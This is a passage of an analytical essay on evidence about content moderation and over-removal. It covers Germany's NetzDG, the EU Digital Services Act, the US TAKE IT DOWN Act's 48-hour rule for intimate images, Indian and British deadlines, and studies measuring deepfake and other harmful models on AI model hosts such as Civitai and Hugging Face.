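Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared users within Germany, using all surviving tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, more than 800,000 in total. After the law, average toxicity among the previously most toxic quarter of users fell by 0.073, or 19 per cent, relative to everyone else. Among AfD followers it fell by 0.018, or about 5 per cent.

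The smaller figure is probably safer to rely on. People chosen for unusually high scores in one period tend to score lower in the next regardless of the law, and choosing people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem.

The paper illustrates a drop of 0.073 with two sentences. "Refugee scum must be removed from Germany" scores 0.92, and "these refugees should get out of Germany" scores 0.84. Both express the same demand, but the second leaves out the insult. A toxicity score measures how offensive a sentence is likely to seem, so neither a court nor a researcher can use it to determine whether the sentence is a crime. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41, slightly above the average for tweets about refugees, and few people would call it criminal.

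Jiménez Durán and colleagues also checked whether the law had driven people away. The most toxic users posted more tweets about refugees after it. The number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8 per cent, relative to other websites and other countries. This weakens the hope that customers will punish a network for removing too much. Most users may prefer a network with less abuse, and those who lost lawful posts may have been too few to affect the traffic figures. However, the comparison sites were Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which are poor comparisons for a social network.

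The strongest argument for NetzDG is its apparent effect on offline hate crime. Jiménez Durán and colleagues matched more than 10,000 attacks on refugees and other anti-refugee incidents to German municipalities. After NetzDG, incidents fell by 1 per cent more for each standard deviation in the number of AfD Facebook followers per head. The effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees, so the researchers think the law made attacks harder to organise. In a separate calculation, they compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 countries, because trends in other countries differed too much from Germany's for a simple comparison. They chose the weights so that the combination matched Germany's hate crime figures before the law as closely as possible. The gap afterwards suggested that the law prevented about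 250 hate crimes a year.

If that estimate is roughly right, it would justify a fair number of wrongly deleted comments, but the study does not count them. According to the study, a full accounting would also have to include any loss of free speech. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort online debate. They suggest that language models could instead soften hateful posts, which might reduce toxicity with less distortion. That would keep more opinions online, but the network would be attributing to users words they did not write.

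### Who deleted 43,497 comments?

The best-known evidence of over-removal comes from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Researchers monitored 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media companies and politicians in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, software checked recent posts every eight or ten minutes and recorded which comments had disappeared. Of about 1.28 million comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then assessed up to 1,000 of the missing comments for each country and platform.

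| | Comments that disappeared | Disappeared comments judged lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, suggests that NetzDG may explain why Germany has the highest shares of lawful comments among those deleted. Its director, Mchangama (2024), goes a little further in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, an article about the findings. He says they suggest that platforms are "excessively cautious", possibly because of the fines.

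The data do not show who deleted a comment. It may have been Facebook or YouTube, the newspaper or politician who ran the page, or the commenter, perhaps because of a typo. NetzDG put no duty on page owners or commenters. Mchangama points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, says it finds nearly 95 per cent of the hate speech it acts on before any user reports it. That figure covers only Meta's own removals, so it does not show what share of the missing comments Meta removed.

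Some lawful comments are spam, which hardly anybody would defend. On the Swedish Facebook pages, spam made up 29.5 per cent of the missing comments, including advertisements for love spells and unauthorised betting. If a page's moderators delete 95 spam comments and five criminal ones, 95 per cent of the deleted comments are lawful, but no opinions have been suppressed. Spam explains only part of the result, however, because more than half of the missing comments in every country and on both platforms were ordinary opinions without insults. This is the study's most troubling finding, although it is not known whether the platforms removed those comments.

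The comparison between countries provides little evidence that NetzDG caused comments to disappear. Comments disappeared from the German Facebook pages half as often as from the French ones, although France had no such law in force. Within Germany, YouTube comments were about twenty times as likely to disappear as Facebook comments, although the law applied equally to both. An earlier Danish study with a similar method found that 6.2 per cent of comments on five media pages disappeared. Of those, 98.9 per cent were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube, even though NetzDG did not apply in Denmark.

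The high lawful share on German Facebook also rests on very few cases, since an unlawful share of 0.3 per cent among 1,000 comments is three comments. France may have had more unlawful comments because a policeman shot a teenager during the study and riots followed. Another possible reason is that French law punishes some insults to public officials that Swedish law doesn't.

The Future of Free Speech also suggests that over-removal may be a bigger problem than the failure to remove unlawful material, but its lawyers never examined the comments that stayed up, so they could not compare the two. The study does put an upper limit on over-removal. Even if Facebook itself deleted every missing comment, more than 99 per cent of the comments on those German pages stayed up. By the same reasoning, up to 11 per cent of comments on German YouTube channels were lawful and disappeared, which would be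 a serious loss if YouTube removed most of them.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation, began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023 and to the rest on February 17, 2024. Germany was repealing NetzDG by June 2024. The DSA doesn't include NetzDG's 24-hour and seven-day limits. Platforms must handle complaints "in a timely manner" and, to keep their protection from liability, remove unlawful material "expeditiously" once they know about it.

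It also gives more protection to people whose posts are removed. A host must tell them what it removed and why, and whether it relied on the law or on its own terms. This duty covers all hosting services, so it should apply to model hosts with European users. Larger platforms must also let people contest a decision, first with the platform and then before a certified outside body. The person who reported an item can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up. A woman whose complaint about an intimate picture was rejected could therefore appeal, which neither the American counter-notice procedure nor the students' maze game allowed.

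The platform does not have to follow the outside body's decision, so the remedy is weaker than the one in Fiala and Husovec's experiment. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, argues that both NetzDG and the new Act endanger free expression by delegating such decisions.

The share of appealed decisions that a platform or an outside body reverses is a poor measure of over-removal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 600 of the wrong removals and 400 of the right ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The reversal rate is 60 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all removals were wrong. The other 9,400 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed. If more users whose posts were rightly removed appealed, the reversal rate would fall without any improvement in the platform's decisions. A reversal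 may also mean only that the platform misread its own terms, in which case it is not evidence of the law's effect.

The platforms must send their reasons for each removal to a public database, but so far this hasn't solved the problem of unlabelled deletions. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms attribute more than 99 per cent of their decisions to their own terms and under 1 per cent to the law. A platform need not work out whether a post is unlawful if its terms already forbid it, and skipping that step saves money. Under NetzDG, Facebook's reviewers also checked posts against the company's terms before considering the law.

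### How long unlawful material stays up

Truong and colleagues used the small legal share of the database to measure speed. They took every removal in 2024 that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat had labelled as illegal content and counted the days between posting and removal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious. They then fitted a curve in which the chance that an item is still up after *t* days is

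P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay. If τ is 31 days, about 37 per cent of the items are still up after 31 days.

The estimated delays were 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. These differences don't reliably measure diligence, because about 92 per cent of YouTube's removals concerned copyright, and an owner may discover a video years after it was posted. For hate speech alone, the delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok took 6 days on average to remove intimate images published without consent.

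To test how much these delays matter, the researchers simulated a network of about 10,000 users, with connections copied from Twitter. The simulated users posted and reshared messages, and the program deleted the unlawful ones at different speeds. With an average delay under nine hours, removal prevented at least about 95 per cent of the exposure to unlawful messages. With a delay of one day, it prevented about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, it barely reduced the amount of unlawful material in circulation.

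This is a good argument for fast removal, but a weaker one for a deadline like NetzDG's, which started when somebody complained. Most platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours after a complaint, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the item. If an unlawful post goes unreported for ten days and comes down a day after the first complaint, an instant response would only cut its time online from eleven days to ten. A deadline helps more when the victim finds the post quickly, as a woman might if a classmate sent her the link.

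The simulated platform also never removes a lawful message, so in the model faster removal is always better. Truong and colleagues recognise that real platforms can remove lawful posts, and they recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. They suggest that platforms make doubtful posts less visible while checking them. They note that France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, a law with a 24-hour limit, partly because platforms would have had to decide difficult legal questions before a judge could.

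The curve is also hard to apply to AI models. In the simulation, a message spreads through people's feeds and disappears from all of them when the platform deletes it. But people usually find a model by searching for it, perhaps months after someone uploaded it, so a late removal could still prevent many downloads, though it would not undo earlier ones.

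## The US 48-hour removal rule and other deadlines for AI-made content

Since May 19, 2026, American platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image, whether real or AI-generated, after the person in it asks them to. If short deadlines make platforms careless about lawful material, the effect should be stronger under this rule than under NetzDG, which gave networks longer for difficult posts and did not penalise single mistakes. So far, few people outside the platforms have the data to test this.

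### What section 3 requires

President Trump signed the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on May 19, 2025. Section 2, which took effect that day, made it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Section 3 contains the removal rule and gave platforms a year to prepare for it.

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for material its users post. Sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business also count. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, such as a newspaper's site with a comment section. The Act covers nonprofits and sets no minimum size, so a hobbyist's forum gets the same 48 hours as Instagram.

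In the classmate's case, the Act plainly covers the social platform. It probably covers the model host too, because people post sample pictures there. But the Act requires the removal of an "intimate visual depiction", and a file of model weights is hard to describe as one. The woman could therefore get the sample pictures deleted while the model that made them stayed up. It is less clear whether the Act covers the cloud provider. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, reads it as covering cloud computing and storage platforms, but a company that rents out servers does not obviously provide a forum.

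To make a valid request, the woman must write to the platform, identify the picture well enough for its staff to find it, and give her contact details and signature. She must also briefly state her good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual, and include any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this. Someone she authorises can make the request for her. She does not have to declare anything under penalty of perjury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the platform does not have to check whether her claim is true or even who she is.

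The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is still unclear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces section 3, recommends hashing, which turns each picture into a short code so that software can recognise copies. If the man generates a new picture of the same woman, she has to send another request, because the new picture is not a copy.

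Read literally, the Act's removal duty covers more pictures than its criminal ban. Under Section 2, it is not a crime to publish a picture of an adult if it concerns a matter of public interest or if the person voluntarily exposed herself in public. Section 3, which sets out the removal duty, has neither exception. Suppose a woman undresses at a political demonstration and a news photographer posts the picture. Publishing it is not a crime under the Act, but she did not consent to publication, so she could apparently have it removed. This would not count as over-removal, because the rule requires it, but the public would still lose a lawful news photograph.

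### What a mistake costs the platform

A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. This protection applies only where the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that deletes everything without looking might not be covered. Losing the protection may matter little in practice, because Section 230 and the platform's own terms already make it hard for American users to sue over a removal.

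| | DMCA | NetzDG | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | 24 hours for manifestly unlawful posts, generally seven days for others | 48 hours |
| Main penalty | Loss of the safe harbor, which can expose a host to copyright damages | Fines of up to €50 million for systemic failures | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Formal objection by the user | Counter-notice | None at first; added in 2021 | None |
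| Penalty for false requests | Liability for knowing misrepresentation; perjury for a false claim to represent the owner | None | None |
| Required public reports | None | Every six months | None |

The DMCA also protects hosts that remove lawful material in good faith. But a host keeps that protection for a user's files only if it notifies the user of the removal and restores the material after a valid counter-notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to notify the user.

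Congress had a reason not to copy the DMCA's counter-notice process, under which a woman could keep a disputed picture of herself offline only by suing the man who posted it. A dispute body like the one in Fiala and Husovec's experiment could hear both sides while the picture stayed down, but the Take It Down Act doesn't provide for one.

Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, expects platforms to remove almost anything people report. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* (2026), she imagines a platform asking its lawyer whether keeping one post is worth $53,000. Her example overstates the risk, since the picture may be lawful and the FTC may never hear of it, but her conclusion holds even after allowing for both possibilities. Suppose a picture earns the platform $1 and has a 10 per cent chance of being unlawful,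 and a wrongful removal costs nothing. Keeping it makes financial sense only if the FTC penalises fewer than about one in 5,300 of the unlawful pictures that platforms leave up.

The Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", which may partly protect a platform that refuses a request after careful review. No court seems to have decided how much protection this gives.

### The FTC's first six months

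The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. He told them to make it easy to request removal, even for people without an account. On May 19, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one.

Indicator checked 16 large platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a deepfake nude on every one except Apple's App Store. The right option could still be hard to find. Snapchat's in-app menus had no option mentioning deepfakes, and ads for paid removal services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) also found that platforms use inconsistent terms for non-consensual intimate images.

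On May 20, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools and appeared to have no removal process. The agency did not name the companies, and according to its letter template, the warning is not a formal finding of a violation. It is also unclear how much the rule can do about such tools, because, as Feiner (2026) points out in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, the removal duty may not cover a picture that a customer makes in private. If the woman depicted never sees the picture, she cannot report it, which is one reason some legislatures want to ban the tools themselves.

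The FTC does not appear to have sued or fined any platform under section 3 so far. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still only explained what people can do when a platform hasn't responded after 48 hours. Criminal enforcement has moved faster. Orrick's guide lists two arrests that federal prosecutors in New York announced around the time the removal rule took effect. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Neither the arrests nor the seizures depended on a platform missing the 48-hour limit.

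Six months is not long for an FTC investigation, so the absence of fines doesn't show that the agency has lost interest. But if years pass without a fine, platforms' managers may decide the risk is lower than they thought and start ignoring removal requests again.

### Why over-removal cannot yet be measured

No platform appears to have published a count of requests, removals or refusals under the Act. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn asks companies to add these figures to the content-removal reports that many already publish voluntarily. She also asks how many removals they later reverse, and how they count a request that fits more than one law or policy. A platform might remove a teenager's nude selfie, for instance, as child sexual abuse material, as a copyright violation, under the Act, or under its own terms.

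The figures will arrive slowly even if companies agree. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), released on June 30, covers only the second half of 2025. At that pace, the first report on a full half-year under the Act would appear in mid-2027.

Reddit's copyright figures show what such a report could reveal. Van der Sar (2026), in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, reports that Reddit received 66,221 copyright notices in the first half of 2026 and rejected 30 per cent of them. Users sent 688 counter-notices. Reddit accepted 221 and restored 599 items, about 0.2 per cent of what it had removed. That share is small, but the DMCA's counter-notice procedure made those 599 mistaken or disputed removals identifiable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives users no legal procedure for contesting the removal of a lawful picture, so a report might show no restorations even if there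 were many mistakes.

Better counts would still not show how many removals were mistakes. A public archive like the one Urban and colleagues used would expose the victims, and even researchers with access to the pictures could not tell from them whether the people shown had consented.

Test requests about lawful pictures would avoid this problem, since the researchers would know that the person shown had consented. The Act also does not require a declaration under penalty of perjury, the requirement that ended the Oxford team's American test. Other laws against deception might still apply, and a platform could suspend the researchers' accounts.

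### False requests, political requests and ignored victims

Pfefferkorn describes the incentive as "remove first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use the Act against sex workers who publish their own pictures, against trans people, and against political speech. The law professor Jess Miers calls the Act a "weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Congress for changes to protect lawful speech but did not get them, and has since promised to watch for removals that go too far.

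Trump himself gave the critics an argument when he told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill too, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The remark does not show that he has tried. The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to an ordinary insult or an unflattering cartoon, but a platform that doesn't look closely at requests might not notice the difference. A sexual parody of a politician would be a harder case. The Act defines a digital forgery as something a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture, which should exclude obvious satire if somebody checks.

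Enforcement could be political even if the removal requests are not. Mary Anne Franks, whose Cyber Civil Rights Initiative campaigns against image-based sexual abuse, told Feiner that the law might become a "paper tiger" against the worst companies and a weapon against unpopular ones, possibly including Wikipedia. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to face little trouble whether or not they comply. If they are right, the expected penalty would depend on a company's relations with the government, so some platforms would over-remove while others could under-enforce.

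Supporters of the rule can point to the 2024 audit of X, in which the company removed none of the 25 deepfake nudes that researchers reported under X's own policy. The case that prompted Congress to act began in October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used nudify tools on pictures from the girls' social media profiles. The students' families later asked for a federal law. Pfefferkorn accepts that removals could help. Victims in her research fear that anyone who looks them up, such as an employer or a new partner, will find the pictures. She also accepts that platforms need a request from the person shown, because they otherwise can't distinguish abuse from lawful pornography.

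Little public evidence about either problem has appeared since May 2026. No false request seems to have been publicly documented, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because a user whose picture disappears may never learn that someone invoked the Act, and platforms have no duty to record removals publicly. Victims whom platforms ignore can complain to the FTC. But the FTC's website takes complaints only about missed removals, so the agency will collect evidence of under-enforcement and hardly any of over-removal. If it judges the rule by those complaints, platforms that delete everything will appear to perform best.

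It is still plausible that people will send false removal requests, because they already misuse copyright notices to remove unwelcome pictures and posts, even though those notices carry at least some risk for the sender. Any estimate of how often this will happen is a guess. The failure to help victims was better documented before the Act than the Act's harm to lawful speech is now.

### When a large deepfake site closed

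A removal deadline works best on companies that worry about regulators. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studied three sites whose owners seem to worry much less. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Act, which made its signing nearly certain. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing what it called a critical service provider. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the law. The researchers treated the two events as one and examined whether deepfake activity on other sites fell afterward.

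The researchers withheld the names of two of the three sites. Website A is a forum for sexual images and videos with a section for AI fakes, mostly of well-known people. On Website B, users upload sexual pictures and tag them by category. The third was 4chan, where the researchers followed a board on which people request sexual images. They read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts there, and 86.1 per cent were requests for fake sexual images of someone who had not consented. The people asking often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

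For 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted for two months. Comparing the weeks before and after April 28 would not be enough, because a whole site may grow for unrelated reasons. They therefore compared each deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights to fit the weeks before the House vote, much as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did for Germany before NetzDG. The estimated effect in week *t* is

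effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … + wₙXₙ(t)]

where Y is activity in the deepfake section, the X's are activity in the other sections, and the weights w are not negative and add up to one.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the law had targeted it. On Website A, the deepfake section diverged from its control more sharply than any of the 26 other sections did from theirs. The probability of that result would be one in 27 if the events had no effect.

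| Site and measure | Average weekly difference from the control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfake contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 0.167 |

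Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between sites instead of declining. The results give good reason to doubt that closing one site and passing a law were enough to suppress deepfakes. They are weaker evidence that people moved from MrDeepfakes to these sites, because the study did not follow individual users. Migration also seems not to explain the whole increase, since MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week (about 48,700 over roughly seven years), while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Some of the new posters may only have watched on MrDeepfakes.

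The timing also makes the results hard to interpret. Website A began to diverge from its control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to a British deadline on March 16 for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. An incident took 4chan down from April 14 to 25, so the comparison there begins while activity was still recovering. Because the 4chan test had only ten boards to compare, 0.100 was the lowest p-value it could produce.

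A general boom in AI image tools could explain part of the growth. The comparison sections mostly cover other kinds of pornography, so they can't show how fast an AI section would have grown without the law. Website B's "AI-generated" tag may also include pictures of people who do not exist. Its "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags are more likely to involve real people, and neither changed significantly, though users may have avoided those tags.

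These findings don't test the 48-hour rule, because the data end in September 2025, almost eight months before section 3 required platforms to remove anything. During the study, people who posted deepfakes faced penalties under the Act, but sites did not yet face any for ignoring victims. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were removing deepfakes, so there was no removal effort to evaluate. Repeating the study after May 2026 could show whether the FTC has changed that. It would still not measure the benefit to a woman who gets her picture off Instagram, where her colleagues might see it, even if a copy stays up on an obscure forum.

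### Hours in India, two days in Britain

India has set much shorter limits. In February 2026, its government cut the time for platforms to act on a court or government order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images, including artificial ones, it cut the limit from 24 hours to two.

The two Indian deadlines create different risks. When a platform receives an official order, an official or judge has already decided that the material is unlawful. That decision may be wrong, and the platform's lawyers have three hours to object. With a private complaint, the platform's own staff must decide within two hours, and a small model host may have no one on duty to read it.

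Intermediaries may change their behaviour less than the rules suggest. When Dara tested Indian takedown rules in 2011, one search engine took 120 hours to answer, despite a 36-hour limit. The newest figures, reported in Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026), show that the Indian government's removal requests to Google rose by 61 per cent to 4,006 in the first half of 2026, most often over defamation. Requests may have risen for reasons unrelated to the deadline, and the figures don't show how quickly Google responded, how many requests it refused, or how much of the material was lawful.

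Britain's plan is closer to the American rule. In February 2026, its government announced that platforms would have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report or risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. For a large company, such a fine could far exceed a single American penalty, though American penalties add up if many pictures stay online. Under the plan, a victim would need to report an image only once, instead of contacting each platform separately. That would spare victims work, but a mistaken or false report would also reach every participating platform.

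The announcement has produced no removals for researchers to study. Britain's existing Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, offers only a hint of how unwilling sites may respond. Ofcom, the regulator, formally demanded information from 4chan and Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that either site was removing deepfakes.

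## Measurements of what AI model hosts keep, remove and see re-uploaded

A model host's staff have to judge a file before it has generated any images, whereas a moderator who receives a complaint about a picture can look at the picture. People who download the model may also use it in ways its maker never intended.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model that draws realistic portraits, and 1 per cent of them use it to make fake nudes of people they know. If each of those 100 people makes 50 pictures, they produce 5,000 unlawful pictures in total. The other 9,900 have done nothing wrong. If the host deletes the model, it turns away about 99 lawful future users for every one who would misuse it, and everyone who already has a copy keeps it.

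### What a rule about models can forbid

Whether that deletion is over-removal depends on what the rule forbids. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe three things a host's staff could judge: what the developer intended, what misuse has happened, and what the model could be used for. If the rule is about intent, the portrait model should stay up, because its developer offered it for portraits. If the rule is about actual misuse, the host should remove the model once somebody shows it enough fake nudes made with the model, though it is hard to say how many misusers among 10,000 are too many. If the rule is about possible uses, the host would have to remove the model immediately, along with nearly every other realistic image model.

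Intent is the easiest to check, because uploaders usually describe what their models are for. To judge the other two, the staff would have to track how people use a model elsewhere or test it themselves. Hugging Face's 2023 policy mixed these approaches. It restricted sexual content "created for" harassment, which concerns intent, and any content that "harms others", which concerns results.

A model can also contain unlawful material. Language models memorise some of their training data, and researchers found that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of it. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple request can get a copyrighted chapter out of a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the chapter. British law on child sexual abuse material already covers data that someone could convert into an indecent image. A host's staff cannot see such material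 by opening the model file, and may learn of it only after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

### Gates, licences and early disputes

Hosts have often preferred to make a doubtful model harder to use instead of deleting it. They can hide it from search results, require an account, or switch off the features that let visitors try it on the site. Suppose the portrait model's host asks for a name and an email address before each download, and this puts off half the misusers and a fifth of the other users. The host then loses 1,980 lawful users to stop 50 misusers, or about 40 for each misuser stopped. Deletion would lose 99 for each, but it would stop all 100. These shares are invented. Asking for these details does little if people can give false ones, and Gorwa and Veale found that hosts did not verify them.

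In 2022, Hugging Face tried to restrict a model instead of removing it. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. He had the model post there over 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". The company's chief executive first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the easy ways to run it. Staff then looked for a licence or gate that would limit access to researchers, found none, and blocked the model for everyone. The block probably prevented some abuse, but it also kept the model from people who study how to detect hate speech.

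GitHub, a site for sharing software that also hosts AI models, treated two deepfake tools differently. In 2018 it seems to have put a face-swapping program behind a login, a restriction that was gone by the end of 2019. In 2019 it deleted copies of DeepNude, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes. The distinction makes sense because people also use face-swapping for jokes and satire, while DeepNude had hardly any innocent use. But several copies of DeepNude were still on GitHub in late 2023, so the company was under-enforcing a rule it had already applied.

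Many developers license their models on condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes, and Hugging Face's policy also lets it remove material that breaks such a condition. In August 2023 it removed a model that apparently simulated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, citing a ban on political activities in the licence of one of the model's components. Hugging Face published the complaint with parts blacked out, so it is unclear whether the component's developer, a government or someone else made it.

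This is one of the best-documented cases of a model host removing material that was probably lawful, since satire of a head of state is lawful in many countries. But the licence did forbid it, and a count of removals by stated reason would list it as a licence violation. Two years earlier, GitHub received a request to remove similar programs for breaking Chinese law, and it apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

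A developer can also change its terms. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit output starting July 31, 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) told users that the site was removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to comply. People who used the generator for images the ban did not cover, such as landscapes, also lost those models.

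Whether a disputed file stays up may also depend on the host's budget. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American record industry's trade body complained that it bypassed copy protection. Users protested, and GitHub restored the program after taking legal advice. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also set up a million-dollar fund to defend other developers against such complaints. Civitai, by contrast, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, and its staff had said earlier that year that none of them were lawyers.

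### Models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models that imitate real people. They first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded nearly 2,400 more.

The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than a thousand of the models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people they depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

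A few people did much of the uploading. One account uploaded 975 models, and the 2,804 uploaders averaged about 12 each, but half of them uploaded only one. A host could therefore remove many models by closing a few accounts, though about 1,400 people would each still have one model on the site.

To compare hosts, Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of image models, by hand.

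| | Variants examined | Imitating a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18.5% |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 3.8% |

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so Hugging Face was probably under-enforcing its own policy on most of the 197 models there. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures complied with the rule. Its 1,884 models therefore mainly show how much the policy allowed.

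Neither figure measures how many of the models were unlawful or how many people used them to make sexual pictures. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. About 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", while only 77 had "nude". These tags may understate the problem, because uploaders had reason to avoid words that would attract moderators. But some people download a model of an actor to make fan art or a joke. In the classmate's case, the page for the man's model would look much like the page for any of these.

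Civitai enforced some rules more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce realistic pictures of children. The company could therefore enforce rules strictly where it chose to, although the number of blocked attempts doesn't show how many disguised uploads got through.

### Harm as the hosts define it

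In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) report the broadest measurement so far. They searched eight hosts for 99 words such as "nudify" and "weapon" and used GPT-5 to sort the results by each model's title, tags, description and samples. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 image models whose uploaders advertised a service that hosts prohibit or restrict. That total counts different versions of a model and copies on different hosts separately.

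Two people checked a random sample of 500 models and found that about 12 per cent of the labels GPT-5 had assigned were wrong. The search would also have missed models whose descriptions hid their purpose, so Wang and colleagues consider the total a lower bound. The total cannot show what share of all models are harmful, because they searched only for suspicious words.

The definition of harm matters more than these errors. Wang and colleagues combined the rules of seven hosts (the eighth had none) and counted a service as harmful if any of the seven prohibited or restricted it. A model can therefore count as harmful without breaking the rules of the site that hosted it.

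| What uploaders advertised | Models | Hosts, out of seven, that prohibit or restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 3 |
| Explicit anatomy, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 | 4 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 3 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 7 |

(A model can appear in more than one row.)

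Neither Civitai nor Hugging Face prohibited or restricted sexualised poses, the largest category. Most pornography involving invented adults is also lawful in the United States. Two of the earliest models in the count, both from 2022, generate characters from Pokémon and Naruto. These models might infringe copyright. A model made only for one company's characters is easier to call "tailored" to infringement, in the sense of *Cox v. Sony*, than a site that hosts all kinds of models. But a fan's drawing may be fair use. A government order to delete all 23,947 models would probably remove thousands of lawful ones. The exact number is unknown because nobody with legal training judged the models against a statute.

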